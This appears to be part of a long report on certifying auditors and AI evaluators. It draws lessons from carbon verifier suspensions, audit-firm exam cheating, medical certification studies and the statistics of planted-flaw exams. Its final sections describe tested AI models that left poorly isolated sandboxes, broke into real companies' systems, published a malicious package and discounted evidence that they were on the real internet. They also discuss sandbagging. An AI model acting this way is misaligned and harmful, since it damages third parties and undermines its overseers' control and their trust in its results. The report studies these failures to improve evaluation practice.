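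The title could have helped her present herself as an expert witness. American judges decide who may testify as an expert and do not have to rely on certificates, but few judges or jurors can tell a demanding forensic certificate from an easy one. The lawyer who hires the witness may not care about the difference, as long as the title sounds impressive.

An accreditation body applying ISO/IEC 17024 would probably have objected to an unsupervised exam taken with the study notes at hand. But the college could legally sell the certificate without accreditation, so the main sanction available was exposure by a journalist.

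### The suspended carbon verifiers

The United Nations had much more power over the firms that checked carbon credits. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, companies from rich countries could invest in projects, such as wind farms, that cut emissions in developing countries. In return, they received credits that they could sell or count toward their own targets.

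Two outside checks were supposed to ensure that the credits represented real emission cuts. A verifier first validated the plan for a project, and later verified that the cuts had happened. Validation included the hardest question, additionality, which is whether the project would have gone ahead without the credits. If it would have, the credits allow someone else to pollute more with no additional cut to offset it. The project's developer or operator hired and paid the verifier, but the CDM Executive Board, the UN body in charge, accredited verifiers and could suspend them.

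The UN first suspended a clean energy project auditor, the Norwegian firm DNV, in November 2008. According to Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*, DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects. Later suspensions included two more of the largest firms.

| Verifier | Suspension began | Suspension ended | Among the Board's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 28 November 2008 | 13 February 2009 | No written proof that named experts had contributed to the work |
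| SGS | 11 September 2009 | 4 December 2009 | Weak evidence that staff were competent for their roles |
| TÜV SÜD | 26 March 2010 | Still in force in July 2010 | Approved projects despite its own doubts about them |
| KEMCO (some sectors only) | 26 March 2010 | Still in force in July 2010 | Accepted experience in energy auditing as sufficient qualification |

Most of the problems at DNV concerned records. According to the CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV*, inspectors who visited the Oslo office found that it had not followed its own plan for internal audits, and that an unqualified person had approved one verification. DNV replied that its procedures did not require some of the missing documents. Without the documents, the Board could not confirm whether the underlying work was sound.

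The CDM Executive Board sent inspectors to SGS because the firm's filings on one project contradicted each other, though the Board did not think this had affected the number of credits issued. The Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* says that SGS's internal reviewers had missed the contradictions. The firm had also approved staff as specialists mainly for taking part in earlier audits rather than for having worked in the relevant industry. A rule that qualifies trial monitors by their hours has the same weakness.

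The finding against TÜV SÜD was more serious. While checking whether the firm had made promised improvements, inspectors noticed that it had withdrawn several projects. It had given some of these a favourable opinion despite doubting their additionality. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* says this cast doubt on the firm's ability to resist "undue pressure". The Board also rejected the firm's view that three months' work in a technical area was enough experience to judge projects there.

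### What the suspensions achieved

A suspended verifier could not submit new projects for registration or request new credits, so its clients had to wait. TÜV SÜD could keep working under existing contracts but could not file the results, and it had six months to fix its problems or lose its accreditation. When the CDM Executive Board lifted DNV's suspension, it ordered another visit within three months and a check of five randomly selected projects, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

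Yet DNV told Reuters, days after the suspension, that it had lost no clients. It expected to be back in business by January, and switching verifiers would also have taken time. An official at a trade association predicted that the suspension would make other verifiers more diligent but would also reduce the supply of verifiers, who were already scarce. The *Thirty-fourth progress report* of the UN's CDM Accreditation Panel includes a proposal to protect projects whose verifier is suspended. If such protection works well, clients have less reason to avoid a risky verifier.

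*2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), a report for the environmental group WWF, graded the five busiest verifiers by what the Board did with projects they had approved. TÜV Nord got the highest grade, a D. Bureau Veritas, which later overlooked building violations at Rana Plaza, got an F. The share of projects that the Board registered without objection had fallen from 41 to 36 percent since the previous rating in 2009.

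These grades measure agreement with the Board rather than accuracy. The Board may have become stricter, and it issued some guidance only after verifiers had finished their work. Schneider and Mohr found that failure to show additionality was a reason for about 80 percent of rejections, but also that the rules on additionality were often unclear. Suspending a firm can punish carelessness, but it doesn't help other firms decide whether a wind farm would have been built anyway. Lex de Jonge, who chaired the Board in 2009, was more hopeful in *State and Trends of the Carbon Market 2010* (2010). He reported that the Board was asking to review 60 percent of registration requests, down from 70 percent.

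Staff competence was a problem in all four suspensions, so Schneider and Mohr recommended training courses with exams for verifiers' employees. They also wanted the Board to publish its inspection reports. The Board had published its reasons for each suspension but not the reports themselves, and until November 2008 it had not named the firms it inspected. It was introducing a scoring system for verifiers, but Schneider and Mohr calculated that a firm could wrongly accept additionality in 60 percent of its projects before its score led to an inspection.

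### Cheating at KPMG and EY

Accountants who audit American listed companies face stronger oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, can fine their firms or bar them from this work. A separate regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the audits.

In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million after staff shared answers to internal training exams, including some required because of an earlier SEC case. Some staff had also altered a web link to lower the pass mark on their own exams, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. In the same case, the SEC found that KPMG had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and had revised its files before the inspectors came, which defeats the purpose of back-checks.

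In June 2022, EY paid a $100 million penalty, the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm. Dozens of its auditors had sent or received answers to ethics exams required for accounting licences, and hundreds had cheated on other courses. EY had also misled the SEC. When the agency asked about cheating in 2019, the firm implied that it had no current problem, although an employee had just reported one, and it never corrected the answer.

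Both firms admitted the facts, and the SEC published them in detail, whereas CREST kept its investigator's report on its exam leak confidential. The fines were large by the standards of exam scandals, but EY's worldwide revenue in 2022 was about $45 billion, more than 400 times its fine. Neither firm lost the right to audit. Four firms audit most large American companies, so barring one would have caused serious disruption. The UN had a similar problem with DNV, though it was able to suspend DNV for 11 weeks.

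Cheating continued at KPMG's Dutch firm for years after the American case became public. In 2024, the PCAOB fined the Dutch firm $25 million because hundreds of its staff had shared exam answers between 2017 and 2022. The American fine may have had less effect there because the Dutch firm is a separate company. Employees may also have seen the training exams as a formality, with little to gain from studying and, until someone reported them, little to fear from copying.

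### Accountants and engineers

Many large companies publish sustainability reports on matters such as their emissions, water use and treatment of workers, and hire an outside firm to give assurance on them. Accountants and engineers now compete for this newer kind of audit. Accounting firms do most of the work in much of Europe, while engineering and specialist firms have a large share in the United States.

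Accountants argue that they already have the institutions that make assurance trustworthy. Their rules restrict them from owning shares in a client or checking their own work, public regulators inspect many of their firms, and investors can sometimes sue them over a negligent opinion. Specialists reply that none of this helps an auditor who does not understand the subject. For example, an accountant can trace a chemical plant's greenhouse gas figure from the log of its chimney sensor to the published report, but an engineer may notice that the sensor is in the wrong place, so every figure in the log is too low.

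Accountants and technical specialists have both fallen short in their supposed strengths. EY auditors cheated on exams in ethics, the quality accountants emphasise most. The suspended carbon verifiers were technical specialists, yet the Board repeatedly faulted them for not showing that their staff knew the subject. Knowing a firm's profession helps a buyer decide which weaknesses to look for, but it is not enough to establish whether a particular team is competent or independent.

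International standard-setters have tried to avoid choosing between the two. ISSA 5000, a standard for sustainability assurance published in November 2024, can be used by accountants and others. The person leading the work must be skilled in assurance and know enough about sustainability to take responsibility for the conclusion, but can bring in experts. A companion ethics standard followed in January 2025, with independence rules comparable to those for financial audits. Most provisions of both standards apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

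Setting the same rules for all firms is fairer than reserving the market for one profession, but someone still has to enforce them. An audit regulator can inspect an accounting firm that breaks the ethics standard, but a specialist firm may answer only to an accreditation body that it pays, or to nobody if it adopted the standard voluntarily.

The European Union dealt with this problem in its 2022 directive on sustainability reporting. Each member country may let accredited specialists compete with auditors, but must hold the specialists to equivalent requirements on exams, independence, quality checks and penalties. France opened its market this way. The directive would eventually have covered roughly 50,000 companies. It required limited assurance, in which the assurer reports only whether anything it saw suggests the report is materially wrong. The EU planned to later require reasonable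 assurance, a positive opinion that takes more testing.

The EU then cut back these plans. In 2025, it postponed the rules for companies that had not yet started reporting. Amendments adopted in 2026 limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which excludes most of the original 50,000. They also drop the move to reasonable assurance. Specialists may still compete where a country allows it, but they have fewer potential clients to help cover the cost of accreditation and supervision. Large accounting firms already pay much of that cost for their financial audits. Limited assurance may also favour these firms, because it involves less testing and therefore less need for the technical skill to spot a badly placed sensor.

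### What gives discipline its force

Overseers find it easier to punish a firm that does not pay them. Congress sets the SEC's budget, and listed companies and brokers, not audit firms, fund the PCAOB. The CDM Executive Board relied mainly on fees from projects, so it had an interest in a large market but not in the survival of any one verifier. An accreditation body, by contrast, risks losing a certifier's fees if it suspends that certifier.

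Independent funding would not have been enough if the CDM Board had not also published its reasons and decisions. Schneider and Mohr used the published reasons to see that the same failures kept recurring, and the decisions on individual projects to compare firms. A buyer who learns only that a certifier is "accredited" cannot identify recurring failures or compare certifiers.

To work, the sanction also has to change what buyers do. Carbon project developers could not get credits through a suspended verifier. An American listed company must likewise use an auditor registered with the PCAOB. But anyone may hire an expert with a certificate from an unaccredited college, and a certifier that loses its accreditation can keep selling certificates unless employers or the law require accredited ones.

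For AI evaluation, a government could write such a rule fairly easily, for example by refusing reports from suspended evaluators. It would be harder to make sure that developers could hire another evaluator. If only two or three firms can test the most capable models, suspending one will delay releases or overload the others, and the overseer will face pressure to settle for a fine. Training and approving more evaluators would make the threat of suspension more believable, even if none of the new ones were better than the existing firms.

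## Whether certified people do better work

Accreditation bodies don't ask certifiers to show that certificate holders do better work than people without a certificate, and few certifiers have tried to find out. Showing this would take evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts performance on the job. For AI evaluators, the obvious measures of performance are how many real faults they find and how many false ones they report.

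### Three explanations for a better result

Suppose certified evaluators find 60 percent of the faults in a system and uncertified ones find 50 percent. Preparing for the certificate may have taught the certified evaluators skills that help, or the exam may have screened out weaker candidates. More capable people may also have been more likely to apply, in which case the certified group would do better even if the certifier passed candidates at random.

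The certificate helps a client choose between two evaluators whichever of the three explanations is right, but a government that wants to make it compulsory needs to know which one is. If the gap comes from who applies, it disappears once everyone has to apply. If it comes from the exam screening out weaker evaluators, a requirement raises average quality but leaves fewer evaluators. A requirement makes individual evaluators better only if the gap comes from training.

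Researchers have separated these explanations by studying National Board certification, a voluntary American certificate for schoolteachers. Candidates submit lesson videos, samples of pupils' work and written commentaries, and sit tests. *The Signaling, Screening, and Human Capital Effects of National Board Certification* (Barrow, Cavalluzzo and colleagues, 2020) used school records from Kentucky and Chicago to compare the same teachers over time. Going through the process, which could take nearly two years, did not make them better at raising test scores. Successful applicants were at best slightly better at this than unsuccessful ones.

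J-PAL's *Certification, Teacher Effectiveness, and Student Learning in the United States* describes an experiment in Los Angeles with 99 pairs of teachers. Both teachers in each pair taught the same grade in the same school, but only one had ever applied for certification. The researchers worked with principals to draw up two class lists for each pair and randomly assigned one to each teacher, so neither could arrange to get the easier class.

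Pupils of certified teachers scored 0.22 standard deviations higher in maths than pupils of applicants who had failed, which suggests that the assessment picked out the better applicants. But they did not clearly outperform pupils whose teachers had never applied, so a principal could not have used the certificate to choose between a holder and a teacher who had never applied. *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness*, the paper on the experiment, reports that pupils of applicants with high assessment scores did better than the comparison classes and pupils of applicants with low scores did worse, which made the scores more useful than the certificate.

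### ACRP's study of monitors

The most relevant comparison for AI evaluators comes from clinical trial monitoring. In 2019, ACRP's *Study: Certified CRAs on Average Perform Better* compared monitors who held ACRP's certificate with monitors who did not. More than 500 American and Canadian monitors had completed a simulated site visit run by the company CRA Assessments.

*Why CRA Proficiency Needs A Boost From Better Assessment And Training* (DeWolfe, 2025) describes the simulation. Monitors learn a trial protocol, then spend about six hours reviewing a virtual site's consent forms, patient records and drug logs. The designers have planted problems in these documents, and a monitor's score is the percentage of problems found. An earlier account, *CRA Skills Lacking in Critical Areas* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2018), reports that two scorers mark each monitor's notes independently and a third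 settles any disagreement.

| Type of problem | Extra problems certified monitors found |
|---|---|
| Informed consent | 14% |
| Compliance with the protocol | 10% |
| Ethics committee submissions and approvals | 26% |
| Source documents and source data verification | 23% |
| Possible fraud, misconduct and delegation of authority | 19% |

These percentages appear to be relative. If uncertified monitors found half of the consent problems, for example, certified ones found 57 percent. That difference would be worthwhile, and it is encouraging that people certified by a multiple-choice exam did better at a practical task. But ACRP did not say in its announcement how many of the 500 were certified, how uncertain the differences were, or whether it had adjusted for experience.

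Both organisations also had an interest in the result, because ACRP sells the exam and CRA Assessments sells the simulation. DeWolfe, CRA Assessments' chief executive, said in the same announcement that even certified monitors had room to improve and that the industry should use independent competence assessment more.

Other results from the simulation make it less likely that certified monitors scored higher because of experience, even though ACRP requires thousands of hours of monitoring before the exam. Applied Clinical Trials reported on 579 monitors at one contract research organisation, where the most junior grade averaged 64 percent and senior monitors 60 percent. In DeWolfe's later data on more than 1,000 monitors, senior monitors had three times as much experience as the grade below but the same average score. The remaining explanations are self-selection, the exam and the preparation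 for it. Ambitious monitors may be more likely to apply, and employers that pay exam fees may also train their staff better.

ACRP's similar claims about the doctors who lead trials are weaker. Its *Study: Credentialed Principal Investigators and CRCs Perform Better* (2019) cites research in which certified investigators had fewer protocol deviations and better results in government inspections. Only 2 percent of active investigators were certified in 2017, and candidates needed two years of work as an investigator in the previous five. In 2015, 64 percent of all investigators had worked on only one trial. A comparison that doesn't account for experience is therefore largely comparing experienced investigators with beginners.

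There is some evidence that training can help. *An Objective Study of Clinical Research Coordinator Work Quality* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports, citing DeWolfe, that focused training raised monitors' average score on protocol requirements from 51 to 68 percent. Some of the gain could come from having done a simulation before, so a proper test would need a second group that repeated the simulation without the training.

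### Exam scores and hospital deaths

Medicine has better data because hospitals record what happens to each patient. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on hospital wards. It links the doctors' scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It compares doctors within the same hospital and adjusts for differences between patients.

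Overall, 3.5 percent of patients died within seven days. The death rate was 8 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 3.1 to 13 percent) among patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than among patients of those in the bottom quarter, or roughly 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The seven-day readmission rate was also 9.3 percent lower, but exam scores were not associated with 30-day readmissions or length of stay.

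The doctors' supervisors had also rated them at the end of their training, but these ratings predicted none of the outcomes, so watching people work is not necessarily a better test than a written exam. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, however, supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication predicted what patients later said about how their doctors behaved. For AI evaluators, too, one assessment may predict who finds faults and another may predict who explains them well to a client.

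In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), a study co-author says the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes". The study cannot establish that, because doctors who score well may also be more conscientious. It also compared doctors with high and low scores rather than certified and uncertified doctors, so it doesn't show whether the pass mark is in the right place.

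The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post about a similar study of medical licensing exams, makes the more basic objection that a death is hard to attribute to one doctor, because many people treat each hospital patient. That study's statistical model also linked having a female doctor to a larger reduction in deaths than having a high-scoring doctor, and linked board certification to longer stays. Anyone who accepts the result about scores but not the others has to explain why. Even so, Gray and colleagues' comparison within hospitals is much stronger evidence than ACRP's.

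### The dispute over recertification

The American Board of Internal Medicine used to certify doctors for life, but doctors certified from 1990 onward have had to recertify. The change created a natural experiment, because doctors certified just before and just after it differed little apart from that requirement.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. After the requirement took effect, hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by almost the same amount in both groups. Annual costs per patient rose by $167 less in the 1991 group, about 2.5 percent of the average cost. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, found no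 differences on ten measures of care at four hospitals for military veterans, but they studied only 105 doctors.

ABIM (2025) publicised a more favourable study of its newer recertification test, in which doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every quarter. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days than those of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter. But the deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors took the test. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* calls this timing the study's most glaring problem and adds that the doctors volunteered for the test and that three of the study's authors worked for ABIM.

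The timing rules out any claim that the test improved these patients' care. It matters less for the claim that the test identifies better doctors, since a doctor's ability probably doesn't change much in two years. But ABIM reports that 98 to 99 percent of the certificates due each year meet the assessment requirement, so a patient who knows only that a doctor has recertified learns very little about that doctor's score.

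The wider evidence is mixed. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked recertification to better outcomes, 14 found no link and 3 linked it to worse outcomes. It says the studies were too poor in quality to support firm conclusions. The case for making AI evaluators recertify therefore has to rest on how fast AI changes rather than on medicine's record.

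### The evaluator effect

Two people who pass a valid exam may still find different faults. Researchers have studied this most closely in usability testing, where evaluators watch people try to use a website or program and note what goes wrong. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same videos of four test sessions. Together, the evaluators reported 93 problems. Only 20 percent of these were reported by all four evaluators, and 46 percent were each reported by only one.

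Rolf Molich, a usability researcher, ran a series of studies in which professional teams separately evaluated the same product. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports that four teams in the first study found 162 problems with a calendar program, and only one problem appeared in all four reports. The teams chose their own methods and test users, so some of the disagreement came from differences in how they tested.

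Researchers usually measure how much two evaluators agree by dividing the number of problems both report by the number that at least one reports. Sauro collected 33 such figures, with a median of 27 percent. When the evaluators watched the same users, the median was 59 percent.

Experience doesn't stop evaluators from reporting different problems in the same system. *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, found these differences among both novices and experts, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen had 19 experienced professionals analyse recordings of test sessions. On average, each professional reported about a third of the problems that their group reported. For about a quarter to a third of the problems that several people reported, one person rated the problem critical and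 another rated it minor.

Competent evaluators can still have low agreement. Suppose two evaluators each find a share *p* of the faults, independently of each other, and report no false ones. They both find *p*² of the faults, and at least one of them finds 2*p* − *p*², so their agreement, the share of reported faults that both found, is *p* / (2 − *p*). If each finds half of the faults, they agree on only a third of those reported, and if each finds 80 percent, they agree on two-thirds. Two evaluators who each find half would together find 75 percent, and a third such evaluator would raise the total to 88 percent. In practice the gain is smaller because some faults are hard for everyone to find, but Hertzum and Jacobsen still recommend adding evaluators.

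Usability is partly a matter of opinion, so the effect may be weaker in fields with firmer standards. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* covers 26 trial investigators whose sites were inspected by both American and European regulators. At least one regulator found breaches of the protocol at 25 of the 26 sites, and both did at 22 of those 25. Both found poor documentation at 17 of the 25 sites where at least one did. These categories are broad, however, so two inspectors can both report protocol breaches without having seen the same ones.

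### Penetration testers and AI red teams

*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* is the closest thing to such a study of penetration testers, though it is informal. It hired seven freelancers, for between $20 and $400 each, to test a login page with two serious flaws planted in it. Five found neither flaw, including all three who mentioned the CEH certificate or its course. The other two, who both claimed to hold the OSCP, found one each, although one of them misdiagnosed the cause. This fits the idea that a practical exam is a better filter, but seven people are far too few to show it. The certificates were also only claims on an online marketplace, and one of the two freelancers who claimed the OSCP was the most expensive of the seven.

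In *Less is More* (2022), researchers asked developers to review code containing two planted vulnerabilities. 37 percent found one and 53 percent found the other. Developers were more likely to find them if told to look for security problems. A certified person with vague instructions may therefore do worse than an uncertified person with good ones.

Instructions matter in AI red-teaming too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, and that its findings depend on who is on the team, what they are told to do and which tools the model can use. Most of the detailed evidence concerns red-teaming by AI systems. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), changing the written instructions changed both the attacks and the harms found. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for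 Generative AI* (2024) shows that whether a model appears to discriminate depends heavily on which AI system writes the test prompts.

Results also vary when the same system is tested repeatedly on the same target. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI systems to break into the same target. The best system succeeded fully in 85 percent of its attempts and the worst in 25 percent. The paper recommends at least 30 attempts for each combination of system and target. An evaluator who reports a single attempt may have been lucky or unlucky.

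Nobody seems to have published a comparison of certified and uncertified AI red-teamers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts only three published joint testing exercises by government AI institutes, the latest from July 2025. The institutes designed that one mainly to improve methods for testing AI agents, not for its results, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

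### What planted flaws can measure

An examiner who plants flaws in a system knows how many of them each candidate missed, and can use this to estimate the candidate's detection rate, the share of such flaws the candidate would find in the long run. When evaluators disagree about an ordinary system, nobody knows how many flaws they all missed.

A short exam gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a candidate finds 8 of 10 planted flaws. The familiar formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives 55 to 105 percent, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. If *p* is the share found, *n* the number of flaws and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

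(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 8 out of 10, this comes to (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49 to 94 percent. The candidate may be excellent or may miss half of the flaws. The table shows how the interval narrows as the exam gets longer. Its last two columns assume a pass mark of 70 percent. They give the chance of passing for a mediocre evaluator, who finds 60 percent of flaws in the long run, and for a good one, who finds 80 percent.

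| Flaws found | 95% interval for the detection rate | Mediocre evaluator passes | Good evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 38% | 88% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 25% | 91% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | 10% | 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 2% | 99% |

If 30 percent of candidates are good and the rest are mediocre, only half of the people who pass the 10-flaw exam are good, even if no one cheats. With a 50-flaw exam, the share rises to 81 percent.

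Claims about one person need even more evidence. A perfect score on 10 flaws is consistent with a detection rate as low as 72 percent. To promise that a holder finds at least 80 percent of flaws, a certifier would have to require a score of 46 out of 50. In one part of the monitoring simulation, DeWolfe planted three unreported adverse events. Of the monitors tested, 45 percent found none and 7 percent found all three. The group's result is alarming, but three events are too few to tell much about any one monitor. The interval for a monitor's detection rate is 44 to 100 percent after finding all three and 0 to 56 percent after finding none, so the two intervals overlap.

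An exam with fifty flaws would last more than a working week if each took an hour to find. Smaller flaws would save time, but the exam might then no longer resemble the job. A certifier could instead add up results over several years, by testing holders on a few new flaws at each renewal and including back-checks of their real work. The total would be less precise if a holder's skill changed in the meantime.

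The calculation also assumes that the flaws are equally hard and that finding one doesn't help with the next. If 20 of the 50 depend on the same trick, a candidate who knows it will find all 20, so those 20 provide about as much evidence of skill as one would. The result applies only to the kinds of flaw the examiner thought to plant.

Someone who flags everything will find every planted flaw and get a perfect detection rate. The examiner should therefore also count false alarms and include some systems with no planted flaws.

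### A fair trial

A short exam too imprecise to certify one person can still be good enough to compare groups, because luck averages out across candidates. Suppose certified evaluators find 60 percent of flaws on average and uncertified ones find 50 percent, and that true detection rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A trial with 10 flaws per person would need about 75 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 50 flaws per person, it would need about 44. Because five times as much testing per person reduces the number of people needed by only two-fifths, it makes more sense to recruit more people than to test each one for weeks.

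Researchers could recruit 150 evaluators who want the certificate and 75 similar ones who do not. All 225 would test the same AI systems with planted faults, and comparing the two groups' results would show whether better evaluators are more likely to seek the certificate. The 150 would then take the exam, but the researchers would keep the results secret so that employers couldn't give the best projects to those who passed.

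The researchers would next pick half of the 150 people at random to receive the certifier's training, while the other half waited. Six months later, everyone would test a new set of systems with the same tools, instructions and time limit. Markers would count the real faults and false alarms without knowing whose work they were marking. Comparing everyone offered training with everyone who waited, including dropouts, would show the training's effect. Within the waiting group, the researchers could see whether people who had passed the exam found more faults than those who had failed. That comparison would involve only 75 people, so it could detect only a large difference unless the researchers recruited more.

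The certifier should not pay for the trial or control its publication, because favourable evidence about certification exams has often come from the certifiers themselves. The researchers would also have to follow the evaluators into paid work and back-check some of their reports, since clients may put the same pressure on evaluators as on social auditors.

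## What AI evaluators do and which parts can be tested

Besides finding faults, an AI evaluator has to choose which dangers to test for, build a safe place to test them and work out what the results mean. Before examining any of these tasks, a certifier needs to know whether there is a right answer to mark against, whether an examiner can observe the skill, and how soon the exam will be out of date.

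A test that the company Irregular ran for several leading AI developers in 2026 illustrates most of what AI evaluators do. The companies have described the test in unusual detail because it went wrong.

### Choosing the threat

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company wanted to know whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm reach sensitive data in a production database. Irregular and its clients considered this an important real-world risk.

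Someone with no security experience could not choose well, because they would not know which steps usually stop an attacker. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. Biological evaluations need different experts. A model may describe a laboratory procedure fluently but omit the detail on which the procedure usually fails, and only someone who has done similar work is likely to notice. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. A certifier could use harmless procedures to test knowledge of biology, but would need a separate exam for cybersecurity.

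Experts also disagree about which threats deserve attention, so an examiner has no answer key. A panel could reject a badly argued proposal but would struggle to rank several good ones.

Evaluators must also decide how much of the system to test. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding that about 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 percent the full system around it. Evaluators who test a model carefully can still miss a danger that arises only when a company connects the model to other software.

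### Building and isolating the test environment

Irregular tested each model with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break in and retrieve secret information. It built a simulated company network and gave each model the target's name and address on that network. Evaluators normally run such tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The isolation matters because developers switch off some of the model's safeguards to see what it can do.

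Irregular had checked that its fictional company did not share a name with a real one, but it missed a little-known website. The environment also had a working internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data.

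*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test that used a fictional company with the same name as a real one. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. In a different Irregular test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

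The developers took months to notice the incidents. Anthropic found its first three in July, when it searched 141,006 old runs, and did not find a fourth, which happened in January, until August. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that developers had not monitored the tests in real time.

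The models' behavior contributed to the incidents, along with the set-up. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. But Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

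Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code.

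Better set-up might not have prevented OpenAI's best-known incident, because the agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

### An exam in safe set-up

The checks that would have caught the misconfigured environments are concrete enough to teach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now expects of outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

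- Before every evaluation, verify that the environment has no outside connection except to the model itself, unless the test really needs one.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because models look for other routes when it is not.
- State what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.
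- Monitor the run live and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

A certifier could turn this list into a practical exam. Candidates would look for set-up faults planted in a test environment on a closed practice network. The faults might include an open connection, a fictional company with the same name as another site, a target that is switched off, and instructions that describe the environment as isolated but do not require isolation. The examiner would mark candidates' findings against the list of planted faults.

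Candidates could then watch a recorded run and say when they would stop it. Irregular points out that this is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make, and existing monitoring tools flag those too. The recording should therefore include many permitted attacks, and candidates should lose marks for stopping too early.

The exam should also cover authorisation. Clients can authorise testing only on systems they control, and an evaluator who is unsure whether a system is covered has to stop and ask. A human candidate should fail for reasoning as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the target was in scope, partly because it was reachable from the exercise.

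Even so, certified evaluators could still run unsafe tests. Irregular's staff presumably knew that a sandbox needs isolating. But the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and people in a hurry may skip checks they know about. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which certifying individuals would not fix. An accreditation body could address this by requiring firms to keep a signed record of who checked the isolation for every run.

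### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

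Normally nobody knows the best score a model could reach, but an examiner can create a model whose best score is known. Researchers train a "password-locked" model to do badly unless its instructions contain a certain password. Suppose it scores 30 percent without the password and 70 percent with it. A candidate who never sees the password but gets the model to 60 percent has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

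*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every locked model tested. The researchers caution that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform without being locked.

Elicitation exams would become outdated quickly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a set of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. Prompts and tools that get the best performance from one model may also be useless for the next.

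### Sampling and grading

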